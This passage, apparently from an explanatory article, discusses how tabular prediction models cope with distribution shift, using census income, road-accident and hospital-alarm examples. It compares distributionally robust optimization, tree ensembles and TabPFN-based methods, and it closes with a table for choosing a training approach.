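| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
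| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift by resampling, because changes in the inputs alone rarely dominated in the natural data. In 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift caused over half of the loss. This figure covers only these large drops, so it doesn't show how common conditional shift is in general.

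When R² is low, accuracy on the old population is a poor guide to which model will do best on the new one. For road accidents, accuracy on the old population explained almost none of the variation in accuracy on the new one.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most conditional shifts in tabular data. For example, local economic conditions affect income but aren't in the census records. They expect strong conditional shifts to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the answer. The results may therefore have little relevance to a car's camera. A hospital alarm is more like the census models because it receives only a few measurements of a patient.

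Tree ensembles did well in six of the seven settings selected for close study. They lost about as much accuracy as other models when the population changed, so their advantage may simply come from fitting the original data better. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) was competitive in three settings and worse in the others. Methods that rebalance the data or enforce fairness did about as well as the XGBoost model they were built on.

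The comparison put DRO at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers built DRO on neural networks and the rebalancing methods on trees, so part of the difference in results is due to the model class. They also chose settings by accuracy on the original population, which tends to favour too small a radius. When they used validation records from Puerto Rico instead, DRO improved markedly, but so did the tree ensembles.

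A separate analysis of 10,000 DRO models addresses the first handicap by varying the model class and the uncertainty set together. Namkoong's lecture *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* reports that model class had the largest effect and that the effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent across prediction tasks.

### Separating changed inputs from changed outcomes

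Liu and colleagues separated the two kinds of shift with a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The difficulty is that outcomes can be compared only for inputs that occur in both populations. With equal numbers of records from an old and a new hospital, the method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict from a patient's inputs which hospital the record comes from.
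2. Weight each old record by the predicted probability that it is new, and each new record by the predicted probability that it is old. Both weighted sets then have the same mix of inputs.
3. Calculate the alarm's error rate on the old records, the weighted old records, the weighted new records and the new records.

In an invented example, 75% of the old hospital's patients are under 50 and 25% are between 50 and 80. At the new hospital, 25% are under 50, 25% are between 50 and 80, and 50% are over 80. The alarm's error rate for patients under 50 is 4% at the old hospital and 6% at the new one. For patients between 50 and 80, it is 12% at the old hospital and 16% at the new one. For patients over 80, it is 21%. The weighting produces a shared mix of 60% under 50 and 40% between 50 and 80.

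| Patients | Outcomes | Error rate | Increase | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | Old hospital | 6.0% | | |
| Shared mix | Old hospital | 7.2% | 1.2 points | Reweight the old records |
| Shared mix | New hospital | 10.0% | 2.8 points | Measure a missing variable or collect new outcomes |
| New hospital | New hospital | 16.0% | 6.0 points | Collect labelled records of patients over 80 |

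The remedies for each kind of loss come from Namkoong. Only the 2.8 points count as conditional shift. The old hospital had no patients over 80, so nobody can say whether their readings would have meant the same thing there. The method attributes all 6 points to the change in inputs.

The result also depends on what the hospitals record. If the new hospital's patients deteriorate more often because more of them smoke, the loss counts as conditional shift if the records omit smoking, but may count as a change in inputs if they include it. The method also needs outcomes from the new hospital, so developers can use it only after a trial there.

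### Worst cases that did not occur

A comparison on real populations can only test changes that happened. If a fault has a 2% chance of affecting each state, independently of the others, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 states has it. The comparison would then show no benefit from protecting against that fault. DRO is meant to protect against such rare events, so a poor average result does not prove that it has no value.

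The census data allow a partial test, because researchers can examine the worst of 50 target states instead of the average. According to Namkoong, DRO was unreliable even by this measure. It helped the worst state on the task of predicting public health insurance, but did not consistently help on other tasks.

Namkoong also found that DRO's worst-case distributions for California did not match the real target states. When the researchers trained tree models on one of these distributions, results improved in the worst state but fell a lot across the states overall. A developer who must serve every state to a minimum standard might accept that trade-off. For most others, the model would have been trained for the wrong change.

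### Where robust training has helped

The results are better when the shift is a change in each group's share of the data. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) worked with models already trained on many other tables. One of them, TabPFN, takes a hospital's labelled records as part of its input and predicts each new patient's outcome by a vote of those records, weighting the ones it treats as relevant more heavily.

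These votes can neglect small groups. In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, a typical member of a small group got only 23% of the vote from records of its own group. The method that Kim and colleagues propose, DR-TFM, changes the weights in three steps:

1. Cluster the training records separately for each outcome, based on how TabPFN represents them. The clusters serve as estimated groups.
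2. Use 70% of the records for the vote and keep 30% for measuring the loss.
3. Use group DRO to train a small network that adjusts the weights, and leave the rest of TabPFN unchanged.

After this training, the 23% rose to 56%. The table gives average results on real data. The first two columns cover five datasets on income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi rides. The next two cover income predictions within Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

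| Method | Group labels | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst group | Income, mean | Income, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | No | 72.1% | 44.7% | 77.9% | 63.7% |
| XGBoost | No | 72.9% | 46.0% | 79.1% | 66.0% |
| TabPFN, unchanged | No | 73.8% | 47.9% | 79.6% | 66.8% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 69.1% | 45.6% | 76.1% | 66.4% |
| Chi-squared DRO | No | 70.0% | 47.8% | 75.9% | 65.0% |
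| DR-TFM, estimated groups | No | 79.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% | 71.1% |
| Neural network, group DRO | Yes | 76.5% | 71.8% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| TabICL, balanced groups | Yes | 80.0% | 72.0% | 79.9% | 76.1% |
| DR-TFM, true groups | Yes | 79.3% | 73.7% | 79.9% | 77.2% |

General uncertainty sets did little for the worst group. With group labels, every method in the table did far better, including one with no worst-case objective. That method gave TabICL, a similar pretrained model, equal numbers of records from each group. Its worst-group accuracy was within two percentage points of the best method's in both comparisons. Knowing the groups therefore seems to matter more than whether one balances them or applies group DRO.

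The mean in this table counts every group equally, however small, so it differs from ordinary accuracy. Each group combines a characteristic with an outcome. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients deteriorate. An ordinary alarm correctly classifies 99% of stable patients and 45% of those who deteriorate, while a robust alarm correctly classifies 85% and 80%, respectively. With the robust alarm, the equally weighted mean rises from 72% to 82.5%, but accuracy over all patients falls from 96.3% to 84.8%. Among 10,000 patients, the robust alarm misses 175 fewer who deteriorate and raises 1,330 more false alarms.

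That trade-off may be worthwhile, but a hospital can make a similar one by lowering the warning threshold of an ordinary model. The hospital should therefore compare the robust model with an ordinary one whose threshold gives the same number of false alarms.

Estimated groups can also be wrong. In both settings where the training data came from Massachusetts, DR-TFM did worse than the unchanged TabPFN. In the one tested on Michigan data, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with DR-TFM and 71.9% without it. DR-TFM reached 76.4% when it used the true groups, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the clusters did not match the groups in the test. The number of clusters also matters. An automatic rule chose two clusters for each outcome, and forcing the method to use eight lowered worst-group accuracy on the five datasets from 72.6% to 61.4%.

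Computing time was not a serious obstacle. DR-TFM changes 8,320 of TabPFN's 53 million parameters and took an average of 24 seconds per result, compared with 214 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning of nearly the whole model. Group DRO on the whole model also worked, with a worst-group accuracy of 69.0%, so training fewer parameters mainly saved time. DR-TFM also raised average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets by 15 to 22 points for four other pretrained models.

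These results are consistent with the comparison on census and traffic data, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy by group, while most of the damaging shifts between states changed how outcomes relate to inputs. Pretrained models have no special protection against that kind of change, known as conditional shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of TabPFN suited small datasets, balanced outcomes and changes in the inputs, but deteriorated substantially under conditional shift. Cheng, Jia and colleagues considered tree-based models the best general choice when conditions change.

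DRO may also help when people stop using a service because its model works badly for them. The next training set then contains fewer of these people, and the next model works even worse for them. Namkoong cites earlier work on an auto-complete service, where DRO counteracted this process and kept performance more uniform over time.

### Hospital records

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), an early comparison that included medical data, applied 19 methods to 15 tasks. Well-tuned tree models lost 6.3 points of accuracy in predicting deaths in intensive care when the patients' type of insurance changed, 5.9 points in predicting readmission when the admission source changed, and 6.1 points in predicting sepsis when the length of stay changed. No method consistently beat the ordinary ones.

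Some robust methods narrowed the gap between accuracy on the old and new populations, but they also lowered accuracy on the old one. A narrower gap is not a benefit by itself. A model whose accuracy falls from 82% to 79% has a smaller gap than one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but it is less accurate on both populations.

Pfohl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They compared DRO with several forms of ordinary training for predicting deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions from patients' records. With few exceptions, no approach did better for every patient group than ordinary training on all the records. They concluded that improving results for a group may require more data about it or less noisy measurements.

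The medical evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from income and shopping data. This may be because chance and unrecorded conditions limit how well any model can predict a death or readmission. If an alarm's error rate in a group is already close to the lowest attainable, changing the weights cannot reduce it much.

### Records from the place of use

Worst-case training makes up for missing knowledge about where a model will be used, so even a little of that knowledge can replace it. Choosing between existing models takes the fewest new records. Suppose half the patients in a new ward belong to group B, so that the two candidate alarms from the earlier example have error rates of 12.0% and 8.5% there. If their errors are independent, testing both alarms on 100 labelled patients from the ward would identify the better one about 79% of the time, and testing on 500 would raise that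 to about 97%.

New records can also go into training. Liu and colleagues trained income models on 20,000 Californians, then added 250 people from Puerto Rico, chosen either at random or from the group for which the relation between inputs and income differed most between the two places. To find that group, they fitted one model to each population and used a small decision tree to describe where the two models disagreed. The group consisted largely of college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education.

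The targeted records improved accuracy more than the random ones, but the comparison doesn't count the outcomes from Puerto Rico that the search itself needed. Liu and colleagues describe the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous test. A hospital could apply the idea in two stages, first using a small random sample to find the groups of patients for whom the alarm's predictions go wrong, then collecting a larger sample from those groups.

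When a "buy one, get two free" offer changed customers' behaviour at the online retailer, researchers could still see new data after their model's first release, so they redesigned it and kept updating it. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* points out that researchers often lack such access. Updating also comes too late for the first people affected, which matters more for patients than for shoppers.

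### Measuring a missing variable

In Puerto Rico, where Spanish is the main language, incomes were hardest to predict for people whose jobs depend on communication. Liu and colleagues therefore added each person's English ability from the census, which cut XGBoost's loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. All 22 methods they tested improved significantly with the new variable.

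The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so developers need some idea of why outcomes differ before they pay for a new measurement. The variable must also vary in the training data. California has residents with every level of English, so a model trained on its data can learn how language relates to income. But if a new drug slows the heart and no patient in the training records took it, the alarm could not learn the drug's effect even if developers added a column for it.

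When the uncertainty comes from a missing variable, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a poor substitute for measuring that variable. A robust model has to make predictions that are tolerable for people with either value of the variable, while a model that takes the variable as an input can make a different prediction for each value.

### Simpler models, causal models and abstaining

A simpler model can perform more steadily because it uses fewer patterns. In the earlier study of doctor visits, logistic regression's performance declined less over the years than that of boosted trees. But tree ensembles did well in most of the census and traffic settings, so simplicity doesn't always help. Developers can include a simple model among the candidates with almost no extra work and test it on the same shifts.

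Causal methods use relations that should hold in different places, such as the effect of a disease on a reading. They may leave out useful signs of the disease, such as a doctor's order for a test, because hospital policy can change them. This is worthwhile if the causes are recorded and developers have identified them correctly. If important causes are missing and differ between hospitals, even the relations that the method keeps can change. Liu and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether the assumptions behind robust algorithms hold in practice.

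A model can also abstain when a patient is unlike those in the training records. The decision to abstain should depend on the inputs rather than the model's confidence, and can use a score from the classifier that distinguishes old records from new ones. In the example with two hospitals, this classifier would label every patient over 80 as new. If nurses assessed those patients without the alarm, the alarm's error rate at the new hospital would fall from 16% to 11%.

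Nurses would then have to watch half the hospital's patients without the alarm. The remaining error rate would still include errors from conditional shift, because abstaining on unfamiliar patients does not correct predictions for familiar patients whose readings now predict different outcomes.

### Weighing cost against protection

A simple bound shows when changes in group shares are too harmless to need worst-case training. Kim and colleagues prove that if each group keeps its own distribution, then

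change in risk ≤ (share of cases that moves between groups) × (highest group risk − lowest group risk)

With two groups, the size of the change in a model's error rate equals the gap between the groups' error rates multiplied by the share of cases that moves from one group to the other. In the first hospital example, the gap is 16 points for Model 1 and 3 points for Model 2. If 40% of cases move from group A to group B, Model 1's error rate rises by 6.4 points and Model 2's by 1.2. A developer who finds that an ordinary model's error rates differ by only one or two points between groups has little to gain from group DRO.

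If the groups differ more, the hospital can estimate how likely the shift would have to be for model 2 to be the better choice. Model 2 is better on average if the expected share of group B is above 23%. If the share will be either 10% or 50%, the probability that it will be 50% has to be above 33%. If an error does three times as much harm after the shift, perhaps because the new ward has fewer nurses, that probability only has to be above 14%. A hospital that can measure the share before using the alarm can keep both models and choose between them after measuring it.

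The table suggests where to start when the developer cannot reduce the choice to such a calculation.

| Expected change | Labels and records available | If errors are minor | If errors can injure someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that matters | Outcomes from a similar population | Train with ERM | Train with ERM and test the worst groups before release |
| Different shares of known groups | Group labels for training | Use ERM unless the groups' error rates differ widely | Compare balanced groups with group DRO, and choose by worst-group results |
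| Different shares of unknown groups | Group labels for a few hundred validation records | Use ERM | Estimate groups by clustering, and keep the robust model only if the worst labelled group improves |
| Measurement errors of known maximum size | Outcomes from the original population | Use ERM | Try adversarial training with that maximum as the radius |
| New kinds of input | Records from the place of use, without outcomes | Reweight the old records | Reweight them, refer unfamiliar cases to staff and collect their outcomes |
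| A changed relation between inputs and outcomes | Records from the place of use, with outcomes | Retrain with the new records | Look for a missing variable, retrain and test again before release |
| Unknown | None from the place of use | Use ERM and monitor the results | Start with a small, supervised release, and use DRO only with a set based on past changes |
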